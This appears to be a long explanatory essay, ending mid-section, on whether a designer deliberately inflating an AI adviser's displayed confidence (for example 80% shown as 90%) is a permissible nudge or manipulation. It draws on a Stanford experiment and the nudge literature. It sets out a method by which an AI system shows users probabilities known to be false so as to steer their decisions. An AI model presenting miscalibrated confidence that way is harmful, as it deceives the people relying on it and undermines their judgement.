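# Is Adjusting an AI's Displayed Confidence a Nudge or Manipulation?

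## Nudges and the adjustment of displayed AI confidence

Many AI systems that give advice show a number beside each answer, such as "pneumonia, 80%". This displayed confidence is the probability that the answer is right, and people use it to decide how much weight to give the answer. They tend to accept an answer marked 95% and to recheck one marked 60%. Adjusted confidence is displayed confidence that a designer has deliberately changed to steer people, usually with the aim of helping them decide better. If the display shows 90% when the honest figure is 80%, more people will follow the AI, and if it shows 65%, fewer will. Some regard the practice as a harmless aid, others as deception for people's own good. Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from an older one about "nudges", such as the order of dishes in a cafeteria or the default setting of a pension plan.

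A displayed confidence figure is honest when it is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers marked 80% turn out to be right, 60% of those marked 60%, and so on. Calibration is a property of many answers together, since any single answer is either right or wrong. A calibrated figure isn't always useful. An AI that is right six times in ten and shows 60% beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort a system's answers into bins by displayed confidence, find the gap in each bin between the confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. This average, called the expected calibration error, is zero for a perfectly calibrated system.

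Modern neural networks, the software behind most current AI, are often poorly calibrated. According to the literature review in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, many of the networks' high-confidence answers are wrong and some of their low-confidence answers are right. Engineers can correct this, but adjusting confidence is a separate step that moves the displayed figure away from the calibrated one.

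Reliance is how far a person follows the AI's answer. Overreliance means following answers that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting answers that are right. Underreliance can be large. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw answers from an AI that the experimenters had described as right about 76% of the time, yet got only 49.8% of the questions right. They would have done far better by copying every answer, if the AI was as accurate as described. Each extra point on the scale measuring participants' confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that contradicted their own.

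### A clinician and an 80% answer

An invented case shows how a false number could improve a decision. A clinician uses scans to decide whether patients have a certain disease and, working alone, is right 75% of the time. An AI adviser looks at the same scans, and its confidence is calibrated, so the answers it marks 80% are right 80% of the time. The clinician would do better to follow the AI on those scans, but reads 80% as if it were 70%, concludes that the AI is less accurate, and rejects its answer whenever the two disagree. The designer then changes the display from 80% to 90%. The clinician reads 90% as about 80%, which is above 75%, and follows the AI.

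Over 100 such scans, the clinician goes from 75 right diagnoses to 80. If the clinician and the AI make mistakes independently, they agree on 65 of the scans and disagree on 35. Of those 35, the AI is right on 20 and the clinician on 15. With the new display, 20 patients who would have been misdiagnosed get the right diagnosis, and 15 who would have been diagnosed correctly get the wrong one, for a net gain of five.

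Some evidence suggests that many people, at least at first, err in the opposite direction from this clinician and read an AI's confidence as higher than stated. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right. A curve fitted to their judgments implied that people initially took a stated 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. With the average starting values, the same formula gives about 83% for a stated 80%, which is almost no misreading. A clinician who takes 80% for 70% is possible but probably not typical of the people in that experiment.

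A clinician may also reject the AI at 80% and follow it at 90% because they are overconfident in their own judgement. They understand the 80% correctly but believe they are right 85% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. Inflating the display leaves a clinician who misreads the number with a roughly correct idea of the AI, but it leads the overconfident clinician to think the AI is better than it is. That false belief then offsets their false belief about their own accuracy.

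### Tuning the display to the person

The idea of deliberately miscalibrating an AI for its user's benefit comes from a Stanford experiment. Developers usually tune an AI by itself, to make its answers and probabilities as accurate as possible. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, instead treated the person and the AI as one system and looked for the confidence display that would make the person's final answer best.

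The researchers first needed to know how people respond to advice. They recruited between 49 and 79 people for each of four tasks and gave each person 32 questions with two possible answers. The tasks were to name the period of a painting, say which of two American cities a photograph showed, spot sarcasm in Reddit posts, and guess a person's income level from census details. Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale, from certainty in one answer through "unsure" to certainty in the other. Then the AI's advice appeared as a mark on the same scale, and they could move the pointer again. Confident answers raised their pay if right and lowered it if wrong.

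Those first sessions used the advice as it stood, roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. Accuracy came out as follows.

| Task | People alone | The advice itself | People after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

On every task, the advice helped people, but they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. On the paintings, the difference was almost 15 points.

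About half the time people did not move the pointer at all, so Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled behaviour in two stages. First, the person either reacts to the advice or ignores it. Second, a person who reacts shifts the answer by some amount. They trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would react and another to predict the size of the shift. Each used the person's first answer, the advice and personal details such as age, sex, education and a guess made beforehand about whether the AI or the average person would do better. The first network predicted fairly well who would react among people it had not been trained on. It also predicted that people react most when the advice is confident and wrong. Most first answers were right, so confident wrong advice usually contradicted the person, and people react more to contradiction than to agreement.

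The next step was a function that turns the AI's real confidence into the number on the screen. The function works on log-odds. If p is the probability that the AI gives to one of the two answers, then A = ln(p / (1 − p)). At 50% A is zero. It is positive when the AI favours that answer and negative when it favours the other. The display function is

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) · (α|A| + β)))

where α and β are two numbers, zero or greater, for the designer to choose. With α = 1 and β = 0 the formula gives back the original probability. Raising β adds a fixed boost to every answer, and α stretches or shrinks the differences between weak and strong advice. The terms sign(A) and |A| are there so that the boost always goes to the answer that the AI already favours. The display can exaggerate the AI's advice but can never reverse it.

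With α = 1 and β = 1, which are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not the fitted values, the user sees 86% for an answer with a true probability of 70%. A is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, adding 1 gives 1.85, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.85)) is about 0.86. Equivalently, β = 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so odds of 7 to 3 become about 19 to 3. The increase is largest for weak advice. An answer barely above 50% appears as 73%, a true 55% as 77%, and a true 90% as 96%. To turn the clinician's 80% into 90%, with α still at 1, β has to be about 0.8.

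Nothing in the formula forces the number upwards. With α below 1 and β at zero the display would tone the AI down. Vodrahalli and colleagues let the data decide, choosing the α and β that made the person's final error, as their model of behaviour predicted it, as small as possible. For each question the predicted error was

(1 − q) · L(first answer) + q · L(shifted answer)

where q is the probability that the person reacts. L is the logarithmic loss, a standard penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the person puts on the true answer. Putting 90% on the truth costs 0.11, and putting 90% on the wrong answer costs 2.30, so the penalty falls hardest on confident mistakes. The fitting procedure held the model of behaviour fixed, varied α and β, and settled on a large β. The resulting curve jumps as soon as the AI leans either way at all, which suggested to the researchers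 that people have little use for advice below a certain level of confidence. Everyone then saw the same curve. The personal details went into the model of behaviour and not into the display.

The logarithmic penalty also limits how much exaggeration helps. In the paper's simplified analysis, people either keep their own answer or adopt the AI's exactly, including its displayed confidence, and they adopt it only when that confidence is more than ten points above their own. The clinician, at 75%, would need to see a little over 85%. The clinician's average penalty is 0.56 when they keep their own answers. When they adopt the AI's, it is 0.51 if the display shows 86%, 0.54 at 90% and 0.64 at 95%. It rises because the clinician becomes far too sure on the 20 scans in 100 where the AI is wrong. The best display is therefore the smallest exaggeration that gets the person to react. Where the AI's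 real confidence is close to 50%, the best display is the honest one, because any number high enough to change the person's answer would do more harm than good.

### What the experiment found

For the test, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new people in the United States for each of the four tasks and randomly assigned them to see either the plain or the adjusted advice. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer rose more with the adjusted advice on nearly all the tasks. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports a gain in accuracy of about 2 to 6 points, depending on the task. It also reports that people tended to ignore advice that showed 60 or 70% confidence, and changed their answers far more often when it showed 80 or 90%.

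The researchers also tested the curve they had fitted to Americans, unchanged, on people in the United Kingdom, with 50 participants for each of two tasks. Final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the adjusted advice than with the plain advice (8.5 points higher on art and 1.7 points higher on cities). People also reacted to the adjusted advice 14 points more often. The samples were small, with about 25 people seeing each version of each task, and the difference in accuracy reached statistical significance (p = 0.009) when the researchers pooled the American and British data. The effect on confidence was much clearer than the effect on accuracy, with people becoming more confident when the AI appeared more confident.

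A side experiment in the paper's appendix helps explain why the method worked. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave the painting task to 100 more Americans, divided among four displays: the plain advice, the fitted curve, one that marked every answer with the same high confidence, and one that marked every answer with the same low confidence. The last two carry no information about which answers deserve trust. After the researchers corrected for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the plain advice, 28.5 with the fitted curve and 29.1 with the uniformly high confidence. The figures are rough, with about 25 people in each group, but the uniformly high display did as well as the fitted curve. On this task, at least, the benefit seems to have come almost entirely from getting people to follow a good adviser more often, rather than from helping them see when to follow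 it.

The method therefore depends on the quality of the adviser, and the experiment's conditions favoured it. The researchers wanted advice that was confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones, so they presented the average of an earlier group's answers as the AI's. A crowd's average is usually more accurate than its individual members, and it was on all four tasks, by the widest margin on art and cities, where the adjustment also helped most. In simulations, the predicted gain also rose with the quality of the advice, from 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time to 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time. Displaying higher confidence pushes people towards the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so it helps only while the AI is the better judge. If the clinician were right 85% of the time instead of 75%, the same 90% display would lower the clinician's accuracy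 to 80%.

Participants also got no feedback after each question on whether they or the AI had been right, though they knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time overall. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned after each of 50 trials whether the AI had been correct, and some of them saw an AI that overstated its confidence. That group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, matching the group that saw a better calibrated AI. A clinician who saw enough outcomes would likewise learn that answers marked 90% are right 80% of the time. But the same feedback would teach the clinician how much to rely on answers accurately marked 80%, so the adjustment would no longer be useful.

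The participants were members of the public answering quiz-like questions in a single session. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested no experts, such as doctors making clinical decisions, and that they had treated people's behavior as fixed, though in practice people adapt to an adviser. Others have since used the general approach. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a method that corrects a calibrated display for known distortions in how people weigh probabilities.

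Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their method in two ways that are in tension. In the discussion of results, they suggest that changing the displayed confidence can count as a "nudge". People have poor intuitions about probability, so a user who sees 0.7 may not grasp what it implies, and a different number might help. In the ethics statement, they concede that the AI in their experiments "can mislead the user". They add that the methods are "not currently suitable for practical use" and that their aim was to show how much human behaviour matters to the design of AI. In the Stanford article, Zou acknowledges that an overconfident AI could talk someone into a mistake, but argues that some such errors are inevitable as long as a fallible human makes the final decision.

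### Nudges, defaults and free choice

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its technical sense. Their standard illustration is a cafeteria. Thaler and Sunstein (2008), *Nudge*, opens with Carolyn, an invented director of school food services, who discovers that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as a quarter just by rearranging them, for example by putting the carrots or the chips at eye level. Friends suggest that she arrange the food to make the children best off, or at random, or to match what they would choose "on their own", or to bring in the largest profits or bribes.

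Thaler and Sunstein see a problem with the suggestion that sounds most respectful, matching the children's own choices. What the children choose depends on the arrangement, so there may be no prior choice for Carolyn to copy. She also cannot avoid arranging the food, because it has to go somewhere. Thaler and Sunstein use "choice architecture" for the setting in which people choose, including order, defaults, wording and display, and "choice architect" for anyone who arranges it. Doctors who describe treatments to patients are choice architects, as are people who design ballot papers and the designer of an AI's display.

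A nudge is a change in how a choice appears to people that predictably alters their behaviour without removing options or significantly changing incentives. Thaler and Sunstein add that it must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. By their second test, a nudge alters the behaviour of real people but not that of Econs, the imaginary, ideally rational choosers of economics textbooks, who make unbiased forecasts and never lack willpower. Econs buy less candy when the government taxes it, but the order of the dishes makes no difference to them.

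Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, showed that these two tests classify some interventions differently. A plain statement of fact passes the first test because it can change behaviour, bans nothing and is easy to disregard, but it fails the second because an Econ would act on new information. Hansen treats the Econ test as the basic one. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, keep the wider definition and sort nudges by how they work. Some trigger a mental shortcut, as a default does when people stay with it out of inertia. Others block a shortcut, as when the law imposes a cooling-off period before a purchase. Others inform, like a sign warning that a river is dangerous to swim in. Most of the ethical objections concern nudges that trigger shortcuts.

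The best-known real example comes from pensions. Many employers in the United States offer a 401(k), a retirement savings plan into which employees pay part of their wages. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that changed its enrolment rule in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up to join. Afterwards, the company enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Employees were free to join or leave under both rules, but among those with 3 to 15 months at the company, participation was 37% under the old rule and 86% under the new one.

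The same data show that a nudge can push some people the wrong way. The company set the automatic contribution at 3% of pay, and about three quarters of the participants who joined that way stayed at 3%. Most earlier recruits who signed up for themselves had chosen 6% or more. Madrian and Shea estimated that the default drew in some people who would have saved more than 3% if left to choose, as well as people who would have saved nothing. This was partly due to inertia and partly because many employees seem to have taken the default as advice from the company.

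About 40% of private-sector workers in the United States are now in plans that use automatic enrolment, according to *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, and a 2022 federal law requires it in most new plans. The long-run effect looks smaller than early figures suggested. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine plans and found that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6% of income, after accounting for people who change jobs and withdraw their savings when they leave.

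Thaler and Sunstein call the outlook behind such policies libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions may steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argued that such a policy is libertarian because people can opt out, and paternalistic because it tries to influence choices so that the choosers are better off. Their standard for "better off" has shifted. Hansen observes that in another 2003 paper they wrote that welfare should be "measured as objectively as possible", whereas the standard in their 2008 book is whether people are better off "as judged by themselves". In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) distinguished paternalism about means, such as helping a buyer who wants to save money find the refrigerator that is cheap to run, from paternalism about ends,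 which stops people from doing what they really want to do. He considers nudges to be generally about means.

One of the 2003 examples resembles the clinician's display. Patients are far more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than when they hear that 10% are dead, and doctors are subject to the same effect. A hospital has to use some wording, and either one will influence the patient. But both wordings are true, and a patient can easily work out one figure from the other. A clinician who is shown an AI confidence of 90% in place of 80%, however, cannot work out the original figure from the display.

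The clinician's case resembles a nudge in some ways and manipulation in others. The clinician keeps every option, can freely dismiss the AI, wants the right diagnosis, and gets it more often with the adjusted number, so the case seems to fit libertarian paternalism well. But the number does not reflect the AI's actual record, and the clinician relies on it to weigh one opinion against another without knowing that someone has changed it. Philosophers distinguish rational persuasion, which influences people only through facts and arguments they can weigh, from bypassing, which influences them without engaging their own reasoning. The question is whether adjusting an AI's displayed confidence for the user's benefit is a permissible nudge or a manipulation that bypasses the user's judgment, and whether a changed number might even be a way of giving a reason to someone who misreads probabilities.

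## The case that adjusting confidence is a permissible nudge

The best defence of showing the clinician 90% instead of 80% goes roughly as follows. The designer has to show something, and whatever the screen shows will affect how far the clinician relies on the AI. The clinician can still overrule the AI. People misread probabilities, so a display that offsets the misreading helps clinicians make the right diagnosis, which is what they already want. And if more patients end up with the right diagnosis, critics need to say what harm the display does in this case, not just appeal to dignity or autonomy.

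Each of these steps comes from Sunstein's general defence of nudges. His examples are pension defaults, food labels, cafeterias and, more recently, AI systems that help people choose a car. He does not discuss changing an AI's confidence score in these writings, so applying his argument to the clinician is an inference that he might not accept.

### Some display is unavoidable

In *Nudging and Choice Architecture* (2015), Sunstein argued that it is pointless to object to nudging "as such", because people are always being steered by every government and business, and even by customs and the weather. He makes the same point in an online essay, *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, where he writes that "No website lacks a design." Critics can still object to a particular nudge.

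The designer of an AI adviser also has to choose how to present its confidence. If the calibrated confidence is 76%, the screen can show "76%", "about 3 in 4", "fairly confident", a green bar, or nothing. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that both percentages and words are in use, and it treats displayed confidence as an influence on whether people trust and use an AI. Rounding 76% to the nearest ten gives 80%, while always rounding down gives 70%. People in the Stanford experiment responded far more to 80% than to 70%, so the choice of rounding rule may affect how many clinicians follow the AI.

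The formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used makes the same point in another way. The plain display is the setting α = 1, β = 0, one of many that the designer could pick. If the designer has to pick one anyway, a defender can say, it should be the one that leads to the best diagnoses. (Whether the calibrated figure is a neutral starting point is a dispute of its own.)

This answers the demand that designers leave users alone, but it doesn't justify showing 90%. Carolyn has to put the chips somewhere, but she doesn't have to put a false calorie count on them. Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, grants that some nudges are optional, since a government can choose whether to warn people about smoking. The designer has to display something, but that could be 80%, so preferring 90% requires a separate reason.

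### The clinician can still overrule the AI

Sunstein regards the freedom to refuse a nudge as a safeguard, because officials may lack information, serve powerful interests or have biases of their own, and their mistakes do less damage when people can go their own way. AI displays can also go wrong. Their designers may misjudge how clinicians read the confidence figure, or the AI may do worse in a new hospital than in testing. A clinician who notices something on the scan that the AI missed can still act on it, whatever figure is on the screen.

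People do use this freedom. In the first sessions of the Stanford experiment, participants moved their answers in response to the advice, even slightly, on only 35% of the sarcasm questions and 56% of the city photographs.

Still, the freedom to refuse doesn't make every nudge acceptable, and Sunstein agrees. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, he gives the example of a country that presumes every voter supports the incumbent leader unless the voter says otherwise. Voters could opt out, but there would be good reason to object to the rule.

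An employee whose company enrols them in a pension at 3% of pay can see the 3% and decide that it is too low. But a clinician deciding whether to overrule the AI has to compare their own reading of the scan with the AI's confidence, which the designer has altered. If the adjustment is too large, nothing on the screen shows this, and the clinician would have to keep a record of the AI's results to find out. The freedom to overrule the AI therefore protects patients fairly well against mistakes that show up on the scan, but poorly against mistakes in the adjustment.

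### Offsetting a misreading

The defence relies mainly on the claim that people misread probabilities, which gives the designer a reason to display 90% rather than 80%. "For every behavioral bias", Sunstein (2025) writes in *Nudges and Nudging*, "there is a responsive nudge". His Storrs Lectures include problems with probability among the "behavioral market failures", errors of judgement that leave people worse off. His favourite example of a helpful nudge is a GPS device, which guides drivers to a destination they have chosen. On this view, the adjusted number similarly gives clinicians better guidance towards the right diagnosis, which is their own goal.

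Vodrahalli and colleagues call their approach "human-calibrated AI", a phrase that suggests a reply to the charge of dishonesty. Honest confidence figures are valuable because they give people true beliefs about how far to trust the AI. But a clinician who reads every figure ten points too low will take an honest 80% to mean 70%, and will form the right belief only if the display shows 90%. For that clinician, the inflated figure achieves the purpose of honest reporting, much as a translator sometimes has to depart from the literal words to convey the meaning.

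The reply depends on the clinician reading the confidence as lower than stated. Li and Steyvers's participants at first tended to read it as higher than stated, and for them the same reasoning would favour showing a lower number. The reply also does not cover an overconfident clinician who reads 80% correctly.

Fuel economy labels on new cars are a useful comparison. Drivers find it hard to turn miles per gallon into money, so the US label also gives the yearly fuel cost and the five-year cost or saving compared with an average vehicle. The label corrects a misreading by adding accurate numbers. This may not be enough, because many buyers seem to undervalue future savings. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price.

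Car buyers give fuel savings too little weight, and a regulator who reasoned like the designer of the adjusted display could correct for this by inflating the savings on the label. To make buyers respond as if they gave a $1,000 saving its full weight, the label would have to show between about $2,600 and $6,250. Sunstein considers better labels, personal recommendations and fuel economy standards as remedies, but not inflated figures. Anyone who accepts the 90% display but rejects the inflated label needs to explain the difference. The best explanation available is that car buyers understand the dollar figure but underweight it, whereas the clinician doesn't understand the confidence figure. If that is right, the defence applies when people misunderstand a figure but not when they underweight it, and a designer who sees only that clinicians keep rejecting good advice can't tell which they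 are doing.

### Welfare, one case at a time

Sunstein blames much of the opposition to nudges on "undue abstraction", in which people invoke ideas like dignity and manipulation without looking at what a particular nudge does. He thinks the force of an ethical objection depends on the nudge's specific form. Reminding someone of a doctor's appointment, for example, is not manipulative. He also holds that if welfare is the guide, much nudging is ethically required.

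In the clinician's case, the welfare argument concerns the 100 patients, five more of whom get the right diagnosis with the adjusted display. A designer who knows this and displays 80% anyway accepts five extra misdiagnoses in order to show an accurate number. The example is also stronger than the usual ones in the literature on nudges, because the mistakes harm the patients rather than the clinician whom the designer steers. Strictly speaking, paternalism is about protecting people from themselves, and the adjusted display protects others. Sunstein separates harms that people do to their future selves from harms that they do to others, and thinks that nudges alone are not enough for the second kind. The clinician's claim to an unaltered number has to be weighed against the patients' claim to a correct diagnosis. When someone consults an AI about their own savings, there is no such competing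 claim, so the welfare argument has less weight against the objection.

Case-by-case evaluation can also count against the nudge. In *Brave New World?* (2024), a draft of an article published in 2025, Sunstein reviews evidence that interventions often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same flaw, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. He concludes that a good average effect doesn't establish a gain in welfare. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a set of scans, while eight of a hospital's ten clinicians are right 75% of the time and the other two 85%. If an inflated confidence display gets all ten to follow the AI, average accuracy rises from 77% to 80%, but the patients of the two best clinicians do worse.

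Sunstein also does not think that good results are enough to justify a nudge. The 2015 essay leaves "ample room" for objections to nudges that are well meant but manipulative, especially if people have not consented to them. Under his definition, whether an altered probability is manipulative depends on whether it subverts people's capacity to deliberate.

### Choice engines

Since 2024, Sunstein has been applying this defence of nudges to AI. His "choice engines" are tools, usually online, that recommend options based on what people say about themselves and what they want. Someone who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and has eight hours of battery life gets a short list. For a car, the engine might sort the options into "Good, Better, and Best" for that buyer, taking into account running costs the buyer would otherwise neglect. Sunstein wants these engines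 to correct biases such as unrealistic optimism, anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number one sees) and framing effects. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) adds that such AI can serve the values of Mill and Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because they thought individuals know their own situation best. He argues that the engine can correct people's errors while respecting their freedom to choose.

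An adjusted confidence display could be a small choice engine. It responds to a known bias and leaves the decision with the user. It could even be personalized, with α and β fitted to each clinician, which would address the harm that the common display does to two of them.

But the engines in the 2024 draft steer people with rankings, defaults and small obstacles. An engine that Sunstein would call moderately paternalistic might give the user more information, ask "are you sure you want to?" or require several clicks. The equivalent for the clinician would be a message saying that the AI has been right more often than they have on scans like this, with a request to confirm before overruling it. That would put pressure on the clinician without showing a false number. Sunstein also wants people to be able to look behind a recommendation, for instance by seeing the rankings with and without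 the environmental costs, or by choosing between a "Keep It Simple" version and a "Tell Me Everything" version. The clinician's screen could likewise show 90% and keep the unadjusted 80% one click away.

It is unclear whether the adjustment would still work if it were disclosed. Sunstein cites experiments in which telling people about a default did not reduce its effect, and for some people disclosure may even strengthen a default, because they take the default as advice. Disclosure is more likely to weaken the effect of an inflated number, since a clinician who learns that 90% stands for 80% may go back to treating the answer as if it were right 70% of the time.

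Sunstein acknowledges that engines may be crude, have their own biases, or belong to companies that want people's money. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, its first suggestion was to show buyers even more expensive ones to anchor their sense of price. He wants the law to scrutinise all choice architecture for deception and manipulation. A display that shows a probability its designer knows is wrong is an obvious candidate for that scrutiny, even when the designer means well.

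### How three camps would judge the clinician's display

*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) divides the field into coercive paternalists, libertarian paternalists and antipaternalists. All three groups agree that people at least sometimes make mistakes, but they disagree about what follows from this.

Coercive paternalists, such as the philosopher Sarah Conly, think that human error justifies mandates and bans when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They object that nudges do too little, and would ask why the hospital leaves the decision open. If the AI's answer were final on scans marked 80%, 80 of every 100 patients would get the right diagnosis, the same as with the inflated display, and the hospital could announce the rule and show the true figure. A rule would also have helped in the Stanford experiment, where people who saw the plain advice did worse than the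 advice itself on all four tasks. The 2026 paper accepts that the case for coercion gets stronger when all or most choosers err.

According to the same paper, libertarian paternalism does better when choosers differ. A rule would bind even a clinician who is right 85% of the time, whereas that clinician can disregard a display. A libertarian paternalist could approve of the 90% figure on those grounds, provided it left clinicians better off by their own judgment. But Sunstein distinguishes educative nudges, such as warnings and reminders, from architectural ones, such as defaults and layouts. An educative nudge here could be a screen showing that the AI was right on 80 of the last 100 scans like this one and the clinician on 75. A consistent libertarian paternalist would probably try that first and consider the inflated number only if clinicians ignored the comparison.

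Antipaternalists such as the psychologist Ralph Hertwig prefer "boosts", which improve people's own ability to decide. They would teach the clinician what 80% means and let them see how the AI's answers turn out. Li and Steyvers's participants learned quickly from this kind of feedback. Some antipaternalists would also question whether the clinician is making a mistake. The 80% may have been measured on younger patients or better scanners, in which case a clinician who treats it as 70% is making a sensible allowance. The designer would then be overriding knowledge that the designer lacks. Sunstein thinks antipaternalism makes most sense when choosers vary, are well informed and have no relevant bias. The invented case assumes that the clinician is biased, but a real designer would have to find out whether that was true.

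With the invented numbers, a mandate, an inflated display and successful training all lead to 80 correct diagnoses in 100, so the choice between them can't rest on accuracy. The mandate takes the decision away from the clinician. Training takes time and may not work. The inflated display is easy to introduce, takes effect immediately and leaves the decision to the clinician, but it works only by withholding the real figure. Its appeal is therefore greatest where training has failed and where clinicians differ too much for a single rule.

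### The worry that it works

*Brave New Nudge*, a reply to "Liberal AI" from the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, accepts nearly everything that Sunstein claims for choice engines but argues that the engine's greatest danger "is that it works". Mill thought that judgement, like a muscle, weakens without use. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years keeps every option and does well by every measure, but gradually loses the ability to judge the recommendations. As their judgement declines, deferring to the engine becomes more rational, so they defer more. The Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams taken without it.

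Sunstein would reply that people also choose which choices to make. Someone who would rather not think about pension funds exercises their agency by accepting a default, and insisting that they choose is itself paternalistic. If an honest 80% led the clinician to follow the AI, the clinician's diagnostic skill would get no more exercise than it does with an inflated 90%, so the worry about lost practice is mostly an objection to good advisers in general. A hospital could reduce that loss by having clinicians record their own diagnosis first, as the Stanford participants did. The Cosmos Institute also worries that an engine will come to define what its user "really wants", but a diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the AI's designers prefer.

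The objection does apply to one skill, judging how much to trust an adviser. A clinician who sees only adjusted figures cannot learn what a real 80% looks like, and is less prepared for the next AI, whose figures may be honest or inflated for someone else's benefit. The reply about choosing not to choose is also harder to use here, because the clinician has not chosen anything. It would work for a clinician who had asked for figures adjusted to how they tend to read them, and who knew they were getting them.

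## The case that it bypasses the user's judgment

A clinician who sees 90% has the same options as one who sees 80%. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that people can keep every option and still lose some control over a choice. Their essay *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, distinguishes freedom, narrowly understood as the range of alternatives a person can choose from, from autonomy, the control a person has over their own evaluations and deliberation. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, a blog post that quotes the essay at length, suggests that this distinction often causes a discomfort with nudges that people struggle to explain.

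### Steering without persuading

Hausman and Welch compare two employers. One sets up a voluntary pension plan where there was none, and employees save more mainly because they now have a way to. The other studies the weaknesses in how employees make decisions and designs its pension plan around them, for example by setting a default. The default "pushes" people towards one choice by something other than rational persuasion. It leaves their freedom almost untouched but reduces their autonomy, because their actions now partly reflect the employer's tactics and not only their own evaluation.

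Hausman and Welch argue that this kind of influence aims to replace the chooser's judgement about what to do with the nudger's. The designer of the adjusted display has judged that the clinician should follow the AI on scans marked 80%, and has picked the figure that will lead the clinician to the same conclusion. The clinician thinks they reached it by weighing the AI's record against their own.

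Hausman and Welch admit that persuasion is rarely pure, since an argument may succeed because of the speaker's smile or air of authority. But they see a great difference in aim between offering people facts and valid arguments and exploiting their inattention, which they liken to getting people to act through "force, threats, or false information". The comparison to false information is only an analogy for a pension default, but it is close to a literal description of an altered probability, at least when the clinician is overconfident and takes the figure at face value.

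A toothbrushing example shows why Hausman and Welch don't regard nudges as simply a milder form of paternalism. If subliminal messages worked very well, a government could briefly flash "Brush your teeth!" during prime-time television. Viewers would lose no options and their teeth would benefit, yet this might threaten liberty, broadly conceived, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up resentfully still chooses to, from options the law has openly narrowed, whereas a viewer who reaches for the toothbrush hasn't chosen in that sense. Gingerich (2015) quotes a stronger passage, in which Hausman and Welch call attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion".

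A coercive paternalist might prefer a rule that makes the AI's answer final on scans marked 80%, which would be the clinician's equivalent of the seat belt law. Clinicians could argue against the rule or ask for exceptions, and they could still believe they are better than the AI. The adjusted display leads to the same diagnoses by changing what they believe.

The comparison with toothbrushing is limited, though, because the clinician sees the number, thinks about it and can reject it, whereas the viewer never notices the message. The display leaves the clinician more control over each scan than the rule does, but less control over how far to trust the AI in general.

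Hausman has since become less worried about nudges. In *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (2018), he repeats the autonomy objection and illustrates it with Marilyn, an employer who congratulates herself on having engineered her employees' pension choices and is really celebrating her power over them. But he suspects that nudges are too weak to seriously threaten autonomy. He cites a trial in which reminders, financial incentives and social support together failed to get patients to take their medication more reliably, and he calls nudges "small potatoes" compared with social influence or appeals to fear and hatred.

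This reassurance doesn't extend easily to adjusted confidence. The British participants in the Stanford experiment reacted to the adjusted advice 14 points more often than to the plain advice, a sizeable effect for a changed number. Hausman also defines nudges narrowly, as changes to the circumstances of choice that neutralise or exploit flaws in deliberation. His list of eleven ways to influence people without coercion has a separate entry for "deceiving", which he defines as providing false information. He thinks governments clearly ought not to use deception, confusion or brainwashing to improve people's choices. If showing 90% is deception, it can't be defended on the grounds that ordinary nudges are weak.

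### Three concessions

Hausman and Welch concede that unavoidable shaping of people's choices is permissible. Framing and inertia affect people whether or not anyone plans it, and a choice made under those influences is still the person's own. This exception covers much of what a display's designer does, such as choosing between "80%" and "4 in 5", but not raising the displayed confidence from 80% to 90%.

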